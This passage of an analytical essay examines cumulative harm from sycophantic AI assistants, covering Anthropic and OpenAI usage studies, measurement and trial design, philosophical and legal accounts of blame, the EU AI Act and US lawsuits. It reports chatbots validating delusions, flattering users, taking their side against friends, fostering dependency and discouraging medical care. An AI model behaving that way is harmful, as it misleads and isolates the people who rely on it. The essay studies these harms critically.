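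Single cases are harder still to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on excerpts from the conversations of a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. But substance use had triggered his mania, and nobody can tell from the excerpts whether he would have recovered sooner without the chatbot. When doctors suspect that a medicine is causing a symptom, they can sometimes stop it and see whether the symptom fades. But a family that takes away a phone usually does so in the same week that treatment starts, so either could explain an improvement.

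### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Case reports start with people who are already in trouble. Sharma and colleagues, in a study Anthropic published in January 2026, instead started with a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They analysed it with Clio, a tool that uses language models to read conversations and shows researchers only ratings and grouped summaries.

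1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, set aside conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 7% remained, or 110,233 conversations.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered disempowerment potential: whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, and whether the user was handing over moral judgments or personal decisions. The other four covered conditions that might make this worse.
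3. The model described what had happened in the conversations. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions by computer and had a model summarise each group without identifying anyone.

A conversation might be rated moderate on the scale for distorted beliefs if the assistant repeatedly tells a forgetful user that they could well have ADHD. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for every level.

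| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the assistant | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
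| Treating the assistant as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and mild potential was about 20 times as common. The mild cases may matter more for cumulative harm, both because they are more common and because small behaviours fall into that category. Rates also varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%), but in under 1% of software conversations, which made up around 40% of the total.

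To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases, which is a sensible way to test whether a model can tell the levels apart but provides little evidence of how often it wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. The severe rate for reality distortion potential amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly gave that rating to just 0.7% of the 110,233 conversations it read, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the total. Some of them would probably be moderate cases rated one level too high. The model's count probably also misses some severe cases, since the first step discarded about 12% of moderate or severe cases in testing.

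On the scale for treating the assistant as an authority, the model wrongly flagged some conversations in which users reversed the roles and ordered Claude to call them "Master". Severe cases on this scale were also more common than moderate ones, which is odd for a scale of severity.

Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with more vulnerable, attached or reliant users. This fits the idea that such users are at greater risk, but the same model rated both disempowerment potential and these user traits from the same text. A user who keeps writing "tell me what to do" could raise the scores for authority, reliance and delegated decisions at once.

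The study offers some evidence of accumulation within a single conversation. In most of the groups with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, that potential grew as the conversation went on. Delegated moral judgments and decisions mostly stayed level. The growth could come from feedback between user and assistant, but a user whose worry was already growing would also have a long, escalating conversation.

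Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that potential harm had actually occurred. They found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had regretted an action they had delegated, or something similar, in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because people seldom return to report what happened. They had only a handful of confirmed examples to check the ratings against.

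### Approval and the rise over time

The researchers also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgment, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Approval therefore dropped mainly where users seemed to know that something had gone wrong.

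This doesn't show that users liked the conversations because of the disempowerment potential. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who press a rating button aren't typical of all users. The preference may also carry over only weakly into training. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the ones that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

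Over the year, moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rates climbed over several months rather than jumping on release, so new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal subjects is also unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

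The mix of people who rate conversations may also have changed. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about broken code. If a better model stops breaking code and those 400 people stop rating conversations, 50 of the remaining 600 have disempowerment potential. The rate rises from 5% to 8.3% even though the assistant treats no one worse. Users may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. Anthropic says it can't separate these explanations.

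### OpenAI's estimates of weekly users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, gives rates for people as well as for messages.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

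In the first row, the user figure covers explicit signs, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. At the 800 million weekly users that Ghana Guardian cites, the rates correspond to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some overlap. OpenAI called the rates its best current estimates and warned that they might change substantially as its methods improved. The newer OpenAI figures that Digital Trends reported in October 2026 measure how well its models reply to people in distress, not how many people are in distress.

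Neither company measured harm caused by an assistant. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress or attachment, many of whom may have been suicidal or psychotic before they opened ChatGPT. A chatbot that attracted distressed people and helped every one of them would have a higher count than one they avoided. Anthropic measured the potential for harm. It also looked for signs of actual harm, but couldn't determine how those users would have fared without Claude.

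Bergson and colleagues suggest that their figure of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania. But they measured a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI measured a share of all users in one week and a share of messages. The similarity between 0.013% of patients and 0.01% of messages could easily be a coincidence.

### Counting something rare

As OpenAI explains in a footnote, a detector for rare events has to produce some false alarms if it is to catch most real cases. Take the invented crisis detector that kept interrupting the grieving widow. It flags 90% of the 0.1% of conversations that are harmful (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the rest (its specificity), so the share of its alarms that are right is

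$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8%. Altogether it flags about 1.09% of conversations, which is eleven times the true rate. It would flag 1% even if no conversation were harmful.

A researcher who knows how often the detector goes wrong can correct the count:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

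With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives the correct 0.1%. But if the researcher believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.21%, and if they believe it is 1.1%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. To measure the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, someone would have to check around 40,000 harmless conversations by hand.

If a second detector is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, running it on the flagged conversations would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to about 89%. But two models from the same company, trained in similar ways, may well make the same mistakes.

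### Conversations and people

Even a perfect detector wouldn't measure cumulative harm if it only counted conversations. If a million users each have 500 conversations a year, and the assistant wrongly takes the user's side in one conversation in 1,000, then 500,000 conversations are affected. Those conversations could be distributed among users in very different ways.

| How the affected conversations fall | Users with at least one | Heaviest exposure |
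|---|---|---|
| As evenly as possible | 500,000 | 1 each |
| At random | about 393,000 | about 170 users have 5 or more |
| All on 1% of users | 10,000 | 50 each |

The rate per conversation is the same in every row. If each affected conversation had the same effect as one validating reply in the trust example, and the effects added up, the users in the last row would go from 10% to about 58% confident that other people can't be trusted. Because rates per conversation don't measure accumulation, a provider that published only those rates could not tell a harmless situation from a serious one.

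OpenAI reported signs of attachment among 0.15% of users and in 0.03% of messages. These figures hint at how concentrated the signs are in those users' messages. If they sent as many messages as the average user, about 20% of their messages would show attachment. If they sent five times as many, about 4% would.

A weekly rate also doesn't show whether the same people are counted every week. If the user population is stable, 0.15% a week could mean the same 0.15% all year, or different people each week, adding up to 7.8% of users over 52 weeks. People counted all year would be in lasting trouble, while most of the 7.8% would have had one bad week. A provider could settle this by publishing how many users had one flagged week, five, or fifty.

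### What it costs to follow people

A provider has to connect one person's conversations over months to produce that count. Anthropic's researchers studied single conversations to protect privacy, and the company keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it suggests studying disempowerment at the user level.

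A study of unreported harm needs a file that also serves as a dated list of lonely, suicidal or deluded people. An employer, an advertiser or an abusive partner could misuse it, and a court might order the company to hand it over. It would also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to be included. Users who know the provider is tracking their state of mind may stop confiding in the assistant, which would hurt some of them and make the data less accurate.

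Mitchell and colleagues suggest several protections, including renewing consent during a study and local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds random noise to data before sending it. An old survey technique shows how noise can protect people. Each user's phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads, the phone reports truthfully whether the user had more than 20 flagged conversations that year. On tails, it tosses again and reports yes for heads and no for tails. A single yes therefore reveals very little about that user, but researchers can still work out the total. If 1% of users had more than 20 flagged conversations, 25.5% of phones will report yes.

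The noise makes rare harms harder to detect. With 10,000 users, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points, so the researchers couldn't distinguish 1% from zero. With a million users, the typical error would be about 0.09 points. A large provider could therefore measure rare harms with this much privacy, but a university with a few thousand volunteers would need people willing to share more.

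### A study that could answer the causal question

A provider might be able to identify causes from its logs if it introduced a less agreeable model to a random half of its users a few months before the rest. But the new model could also change what people type. If users find it colder and stop telling it about their loneliness, the logs will show less loneliness even if nobody has any more company. The provider therefore has to measure the outcome using something other than the conversations.

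A better study would recruit people who already use an assistant often and randomly assign them to keep the current version or switch to a modified one. The modified version would ask for the other side of a quarrel and encourage contact with friends. Nobody would get a worse assistant than they have now, so the study could include isolated people without exposing them to extra risk. Both versions would keep their memory of past conversations, and participants would use them as they normally do for a year, without being paid per session.

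The researchers would name the main outcomes before starting, such as time spent with friends and failed attempts to cut down. Every month they would ask participants about these, along with a friend or relative each participant had nominated, since a contented user may not notice a change. People who left would still get the monthly questions. The researchers would then compare everyone assigned to each version, however much they had used it, so that heavy use by lonely people doesn't distort the result. An independent committee could stop the study if one group was doing badly.

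Participants could agree to let a program on their devices count flagged conversations. The counts would show whether the new version took the user's side less often, and whether harm rose steadily with the number of flagged conversations or appeared only beyond a certain number. For the last month, everyone would use the new version. If the groups then became alike, the effect of the old version would probably have faded.

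The rarer the harm, the larger the study has to be. If the new version cut serious social withdrawal from 1.5% of users to 1%, the researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among people at high risk, detecting a fall from 15% to 10% would take only about 680 in each group, or nearly 1,000 if three in ten dropped out. A provider could recruit that many in a day, but outside researchers would need the provider's cooperation to assign people to each version.

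Such a study would compare two assistants, so it couldn't show whether heavy users would be better off without one. Testing that would require some participants to give up their assistant for months, and the people most dependent on it would be the least likely to agree.

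## How intent should count

Intent matters much more to whether anyone deserves blame for a harm than to how bad the harm is or whether someone should put it right. A year-long trial might show that an assistant had left some of its users more isolated, but it couldn't show whether anyone was to blame. The provider may have wanted only satisfied customers, and the assistant may be incapable of wanting anything. Some people conclude that nobody did wrong, and others that good intentions are irrelevant once people get hurt.

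### Whose intent, and how much fault

In the trust example, the user can lose friends without anyone wanting that to happen. The user wants comfort after a quarrel, and the provider wants a product that people like and will pay for. Philosophers disagree about whether the model wants anything.

Lawyers use more categories than "intended" and "unintended". The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, has four grades of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Anything less than negligence is not a fault. The table applies this scale to a provider whose assistant isolates some users by siding with them too readily.

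| Grade of fault | The provider's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It wants users to lose touch with friends so that they keep subscribing |
| Knowledge | It doesn't want this, but is practically certain that it will happen to some users |
| Recklessness | It is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk, and carries on |
| Negligence | It is unaware of the risk, but a reasonably careful provider would have noticed it |
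| None | Even a careful provider would not have foreseen it |

A company doesn't have a single state of mind, however. One team may know that the assistant sides with users in most quarrels, while another knows that thousands of lonely people consult it every night. If the teams never share this information, no employee knows that the assistant is isolating people. The company may still be negligent, because it could easily have arranged for the teams to talk.

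The user's intent matters in a different way. Someone who sets the assistant to agree with everything has chosen part of the pattern, and the provider can fairly point this out. But a person who writes "just tell me I'm right" on a bad evening is asking for only one such reply, and probably doesn't foresee that a year of them could end a friendship.

### What a model's intent could mean

We can ask what a model's behaviour is directed at without deciding whether the model has a mind. A thermostat is directed at 20 degrees in the sense that it turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. Similarly, we could say a model aims at a result if it would change its replies to keep producing that result.

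Researchers could test whether the assistant aims to make the user distrust their friend by rerunning the conversation with only one change, so that the user now reports that the friend has apologised and all is well. If the assistant says it is glad, it was probably just agreeing with whatever the user believed, and the distrust was a side effect. If it finds a new reason to doubt the friend, and does so however the researchers vary the story, its behaviour is directed at distrust. That would be more alarming, because the assistant might get round a simple fix.

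In a weaker sense, a behaviour has an aim if training selected it for its effect, even if it involves no planning. Agreeable replies became more common because raters liked them, much as flowers have scent because it attracted insects.

Neither sense shows that a model could deserve blame, but they can help us judge the provider. If a model turned users against their friends under many different conditions, a careful provider would have had many chances to notice, so a provider that didn't would be harder to excuse.

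### Harm, blame and repair

Losing two friends harms a user equally whether the provider planned it or could not have foreseen it, except that learning of a plan can hurt in itself. Someone who thought of a companion app as a friend would feel worse if they learned that the company had designed it to keep them lonely. Intent also helps predict further harm, since a provider that wanted isolated users would probably look for another way to isolate them if a regulator banned the first.

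Intent matters less in deciding whether to fix a harmful assistant than in deciding whether to blame its provider. A manufacturer should recall a toaster that catches fire even if nobody could have foreseen the fault. Likewise, a provider should fix an assistant that isolates people even if the provider is blameless, and the retraining might be the same however much the provider is at fault. The degree of fault matters more for any further response. A careless provider may need better tests, whereas one that caused the harm on purpose may need a fine and an outside monitor.

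### Is ignorance an excuse?

The nearest philosophical debate is about microaggressions, which are small, often unintended slights against members of marginalised groups. McClure (2020), in *Escalating Linguistic Violence*, gives the example of asking an Asian-American woman where she is "really from". McClure identifies two reasons why such slights seem to escape blame, and both apply to an assistant's replies: a single slight may do no noticeable harm, and the speaker often intends none.

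In *On Microaggressions* (2018), Friedlaender argues that people are responsible for the harm their slights contribute to, even when ordinary blame is inappropriate. Jones explains in *Microaggression Accountability* (2024) that this argument separates two kinds of ignorance. Some people ought to have known better, for example because they ignore a bias they know they have. Others couldn't be expected to know, because their society has never given them the concepts they would need. Friedlaender thinks it would be unfair to blame the second group, but that they must still respond once they learn of the harm, by educating themselves, examining their biases and not repeating the act. Someone who carries on after being corrected has failed to take responsibility.

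Jones thinks this excuses too many people. In one example, a small-town shop clerk who has never heard of nonbinary people greets a nonbinary traveller as "Ma'am". Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones argues that the clerk is blameworthy because his words reflect his own judgment that anyone who looks feminine is a woman, and this judgment falls short of what people owe each other. On this view, he is blameworthy even if he couldn't have avoided it. Jones excuses a person whose verbal tic makes them say the wrong pronoun, because the word expresses no judgment.

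Many readers will find that harsh on the clerk. Jones replies that a speaker blamed for a small slight usually has to do little more than apologize and change a habit, while victims lose more if they are wrongly told that their anger is unjustified. Jones also argues that Friedlaender's position is unstable. Friedlaender allows victims to be angry and to forgive, but on many accounts being angry with someone is a way of blaming them, and there is nothing to forgive if nobody was to blame.

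On Jones's view, an assistant is like the person with the tic unless its replies express judgments of its own, and people dispute whether they do. The provider is easier to assess. Choosing to reward thumbs-up ratings without checking whether users are losing friends reflects a judgment about what matters, so Jones's account might apply even to a provider that had no idea of the result. But Jones's argument about the consequences of blame applies less well to companies, because blame could lead to a large fine or to the withdrawal of a product on which other users depend. Jones's low threshold for blame is therefore better suited to demanding an apology and a repair than to punishing the provider.

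In *Microaggressions as Negligence*, Schraub takes a position between these two. A negligent person wrongs someone in a way they could reasonably have foreseen and avoided, whatever they intended. Hitting a pedestrian with a car is intentional if the driver does it out of road rage, negligent if the driver was reading a text message, and neither if the pedestrian suddenly jumped out in front of a careful driver. Schraub applies this to a sports writer whose headline about an Asian-American basketball player used a common idiom that includes an ethnic slur. The writer said he had not been thinking of the player's race. Schraub answers that he should have been, because the offence was easy to predict and other words would have avoided it.

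To decide how much care is reasonable, Schraub uses a test from the American judge Learned Hand. If $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the injury without it and $L$ the size of the loss, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

$$B < P \times L$$

Schraub also asks who could prevent the injury with the least money or effort, since sometimes that is the person who suffers it. A user could take ten seconds to ask the assistant for the friend's side of the story, but only if they suspect that something is missing. The provider can build that question into the assistant once for all users.

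The effort needed to avoid causing harm can also change over time. Schraub discusses an international student at the University of Pennsylvania who shouted "water buffalo" at some Black students and said it was a common idiom in his own language. He might have needed laborious research to learn beforehand how they would hear it. Once they had told him, avoiding the phrase would take almost no effort, so using it again would clearly be culpable even if he still meant no insult.

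This account's weakness is that it moves most of the disagreement into the estimates. As Schraub acknowledges, the negligence test can't itself settle how bad an injury is or how much effort we may ask of someone. People who think an agreeable assistant does little harm will set $L$ near zero and find no negligence. But they will at least have to defend that estimate, rather than just point to the provider's good intentions.

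### Sharing out the blame for a total

Friedlaender's other objection to blame is that cumulative harm doesn't divide neatly among the people who cause it. Imagine that people keep stepping on your foot. The first few steps hardly bother you, but the last one causes a lot of pain and you are furious. The total harm is larger than the sum of what each step would have done alone, so blaming each person only for their own step would leave part of it out.

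Jones replies that we can blame someone for adding to a pattern without blaming them for all of it. A teacher who snaps at a pupil on a bad day has done something fairly minor. If other teachers and pupils have been bullying the child for months, the teacher has done something worse, and a complete apology would have to mention adding to the child's suffering. Jones makes a similar point about praise. If it takes 1,000 vegans to benefit the environment, the thousandth doesn't deserve more credit than the other 999.

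The problem of dividing up the blame mostly disappears when a single provider's system writes every reply. The provider can also count its assistant's replies, while a stranger who asks where you are really from may not know how many others have asked. Both differences make the provider easier to blame than a typical microaggressor.

Other differences make the provider harder to blame. Microaggressions are wrong partly because they demean people and support a wider system of oppression. An assistant that takes the user's side flatters them, and the user may not belong to an oppressed group. The target of a slight is also often hurt by it, whereas the user may be grateful. The microaggression debate therefore helps explain how someone can be at fault for unintended harm that accumulates, but it doesn't show that siding with a user is itself wrong.

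### Aggression and bullying

The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld objects to the word "microaggression". McClure quotes his claim that an unintentional act of aggression is "almost certainly oxymoronic", since psychologists usually define aggression by intent to harm. He thinks people accused of aggression become defensive, and might respond better if told they had delivered an inadvertent slight. According to Schraub, he also worries that the concept encourages people to look for prejudice where there is none.

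McClure answers that even hate speech can lack a clear intent and an immediate effect. A man convicted for his part in the Rwandan genocide recalled that, before the killings, Hutus would joke about killing their Tutsi neighbours and then share a bottle with them. He saw only later what the jokes had led to. McClure also cites the legal scholar Charles Lawrence on a sportscaster who called a Black player a "little monkey" and insisted he meant no slur. Lawrence believed him but denied that the words were random, because the speaker had absorbed them from a racist culture.

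A sycophantic assistant's replies fall between deliberate harm and accident. Nobody at the provider may have decided that the assistant should take the user's side against a friend, but training it on users' approval made such replies likely. The provider therefore can't dismiss them as bad luck, as it might if a fault in a data centre had scrambled one answer.

Lilienfeld's complaint about the word applies more strongly when people call assistants abusive. The standard definition of bullying, from the psychologist Dan Olweus, requires intent to harm, repetition, and a power imbalance that makes it hard for the victim to defend themselves. An assistant's replies are repeated, and the provider has far more control than the user, but intent to harm is usually missing. Requiring intent helps teachers tell bullying from rough games and clumsy jokes before they punish anyone. But a child who cries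 every night over teasing that nobody meant unkindly is still suffering, and the teacher still has to stop the teasing. So it would usually be wrong to say that a provider bullies its users, but the users may still be harmed.

### Objective or effect in the EU's AI Act

European law doesn't always require intent. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

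1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

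The word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to require intent, while "effect" in the third seems to make it unnecessary. The Commission resolves this by looking at what a technique objectively aims to do. On its reading, the ban can cover a system that manipulates people without any human intending it, for example because training on human feedback rewarded manipulation. The system may pursue an implicit objective that nobody programmed. This is close to the sense in which a thermostat aims at something, and it doesn't depend on whether the system has a mind.

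The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is merely incidental to how a system behaves. It doesn't count this as purposeful if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent reasonably likely significant harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider meant well. This standard resembles negligence, despite the word "purposefully".

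The article doesn't mention slow harm, but *Recital 29* refers to harms that "may be accumulated over time". Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts to interpret it. This one adds that a provider need not have intended significant harm. But it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider couldn't control or reasonably foresee. The recital mentions accumulated harm just after discussing the exploitation of vulnerable people, which Article 5(1)(b) covers, but the European Commission also cites the recital for cumulative effects under Article 5(1)(a).

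The Commission lists five factors for deciding whether harm is significant, and none of them is intent. The table applies them to the user who asks about trust.

| Factor | What an authority might consider |
|---|---|
| Severity | How serious the loss of friends is, and whether depression or other harms came with it |
| Context and cumulative effects | How isolated the user already was, and what the sixty replies did together |
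| Scale and intensity | How many other users the assistant affected, and how strongly |
| Vulnerability | Whether the user was, for example, a child |
| Duration and reversibility | Whether the user could win the friends back, or kept having shorter setbacks |

A flattering general-purpose assistant would probably fall outside the ban. An authority would have to show that agreeing with users is a manipulative technique rather than lawful persuasion, that it substantially impaired the user's ability to decide, and that it plausibly caused the harm. The Commission also wants these bans read narrowly because they carry the highest fines in the act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A companion app is a more likely target, because the Commission's example of psychological harm is an app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which could lead to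 suicidal behaviour.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means. But national authorities can act even if the harmed user never objects, either on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, such as the user's worried sister.

### What the American lawsuits allege

Families in the United States have asked courts to decide how much AI companies are at fault. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn of the chatbot's dangers, and that the company was negligent. Each claim treats the company's state of mind differently. A family doesn't have to prove carelessness under strict liability for a defective design. They must show that the company fell short of reasonable care to prove negligence, and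 a failure to warn depends on what it knew or could have known.

The Raines therefore try to establish knowledge in their complaint, alleging that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company never ended a conversation. Even if this is true, the flags don't mean that any employee knew about Adam. They could still support a negligence claim, because the company had the information and could have arranged to act on it. In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

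Seven more lawsuits filed in California that month allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If the plaintiffs could prove that executives received such warnings and went ahead without a good reason, the company would look reckless rather than careless. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support. OpenAI has also said publicly that some testers felt something was off about a later GPT-4o update, but that update came a year after the model's first release, so this doesn't settle what the company knew at launch.

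Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Business Standard, she alleged that an intimate emotional bond with a chatbot had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That distinction could help people who allege cumulative harm, since a design can be faulty even if no single sentence is. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no verdict was reached on fault.

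More recent lawsuits concern medical advice. Business Standard reports that Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave him false advice about recurring dizziness and discouraged him from seeing a doctor before he suffered a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. On 27 October, Bowen Wan's parents filed their suit over her epilepsy medication. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care and that its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. Neither point settles what the company knew, or should have known, while Wan was using an older version.

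According to the same report, a growing number of lawsuits raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a product that can be defective or a service that offers information. Courts may answer that question in cases about deaths and emergencies, where the injury is obvious. The user who asks about trust would have no medical records and so a much weaker case, and might not want to sue at all.

### A provider that finds out

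To see what knowledge changes, imagine a provider with 100,000 users who discuss their quarrels with its assistant most evenings. In June it finishes a careful trial showing that 3% of people using the current version seriously withdraw from their friends within a year, compared with 2% of those given a version that asks for the other side of the story. The current version therefore causes about 1,000 more people a year to withdraw. Switching would cost $2 million a year in lost subscriptions. The provider files the results away and changes nothing until December.

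A user in May and a user in July describe similar quarrels, receive the same replies word for word, and each lose a friend. The two losses are equally bad, but the provider deserves much more blame for the second because by July it knew what it was doing to its users and had a remedy ready. Judging the provider only by its replies would miss this difference.

How much blame the provider deserves for May depends on what it should have known by then. Suppose each case of withdrawal counts as a loss of $5,000, a crude figure that makes the total $5 million a year, and that the trial cost $500,000. If there was a 20% chance beforehand that the trial would reveal this pattern, it offered that chance of avoiding a $5 million loss by spending $2 million. The net saving would be $3 million, so the trial was worth $600,000 on average, more than it cost. By Hand's test, a provider that had put it off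 for a year would have been negligent. If the chance was only 10%, the trial was worth $300,000, less than it cost, and waiting would have been reasonable. Complaints from relatives or warnings from staff would raise the chance, making the provider more to blame for not running the trial.

After June the provider knew that the assistant would harm some users, even though it couldn't have named them. It might say that it only took a risk, which sounds like recklessness, because any given user had just one extra chance in a hundred of being harmed. But across 100,000 users, the chance that the assistant would harm nobody was practically zero.

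Knowledge of this kind doesn't always make an act wrong. A carmaker knows that some people will die in its cars, but we don't treat it as a killer. It can answer that cars are very useful, that buyers know roughly how dangerous they are, and that it has taken reasonable precautions. The provider can't give this answer, because its users didn't know about the trial and it left out a precaution that would have been a smaller burden than the harm.

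The provider might have had better reasons to wait. A single trial can be wrong, and the new version might have upset people who valued the old one, as happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Taking two months to run a second trial would have been defensible, especially if it had told heavy users what it had found and let them switch in the meantime. Those who stayed would then have made a more informed choice, which a sentence buried in the terms of service would not have allowed.

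Motive could make the provider's conduct even worse, although the assistant's replies would be the same. If the provider delayed because the new version was expensive, it accepted isolation as a side effect. Its fault would be greater if an internal memo showed that executives kept the old version because isolated users subscribe for longer, since the provider would then have intended the isolation, not only known about it.

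The provider also owes something to the user from May, even if it was blameless then. Friedlaender's idea of forward-looking responsibility fits this case well. Now that the provider knows it contributed to the harm, it should tell the people affected, since they may still blame their friends and might want to call them.

Blaming providers more for what they know gives them a reason not to test, since the provider could have avoided the worst of the blame by never running the trial. A company that studies its users and publishes the results may supply evidence for lawsuits against itself, while a competitor that measures nothing can claim it didn't know. Courts and regulators could reduce this incentive by treating a failure to run an obvious test as seriously as ignoring its result, and by being more lenient with a company that finds a problem and fixes it quickly. They would then have to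 decide which tests were obvious at the time, which is easy to misjudge once the outcome is known.

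## How vulnerability and unequal power should count

A provider that means no harm can still owe a user more care than a stranger would, either because the user is vulnerable or because there is a power imbalance between them. A power imbalance is a lasting difference between two parties in knowledge, control or ability to leave the relationship. Vulnerability and power imbalance often occur together, but either can exist alone. A wealthy person who is grieving but has a good lawyer is vulnerable without being powerless. A happy, busy user isn't especially vulnerable, yet has no control over how the next update changes the assistant.

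### Three ideas of vulnerability

Lawmakers usually define vulnerability by membership of a group, such as children or disabled people. A company can apply this definition while knowing very little about a user, and a birth date may be enough. But the definition is crude, because it includes a level-headed seventeen-year-old and leaves out a forty-year-old in a sudden personal crisis.

Vulnerability can also be temporary. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) draws on consumer research that treats vulnerability as something that changes with circumstances such as illness or money trouble.

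The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people are vulnerable to whoever can affect their interests, and that this vulnerability creates special responsibilities. A patient, for example, is vulnerable to her own surgeon in a way that she isn't to other surgeons. On this view, a relationship can also create a vulnerability that didn't exist when it began.

Three users show how the definitions differ. A twelve-year-old girl talks to a companion app after school. A man whose wife died in April asks an assistant about probate and then, more and more, about her. The third, the user who asks about trust, was healthy and sociable in January but sees nobody by November.

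| User | Group membership | Passing circumstance | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Vulnerable from the first message | Vulnerable only during bad spells | More vulnerable the more she confides in the app |
| Bereaved man | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable, with no clear end date | Vulnerable if the assistant replaces other company |
| User who becomes isolated | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable by November, after the damage | Increasingly vulnerable from the spring |

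The group definition works best for the child. Harm to her development might take years to show, so a provider that waited for signs of trouble would act too late. But the group definition doesn't distinguish her from a classmate who asks the same app about volcanoes. A definition based on circumstance fits the bereaved man better, but someone has to decide when he no longer counts as bereaved, and he may not want special treatment two years later.

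Only the relational definition identifies the isolated user in time, because it covers changes that the assistant may be causing. That makes it the most useful definition for judging cumulative harm, but it requires knowledge of each relationship, which a provider may not have and perhaps shouldn't collect.

The definitions can also be combined. The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers that a person can gain and lose, not as a label. If the twelve-year-old's mother dies and the girl comes to talk only to the app, her age, her grief and her reliance on the app are three layers. A provider could help to remove the third by encouraging her to talk to her father.

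### Loneliness and the EU's closed list

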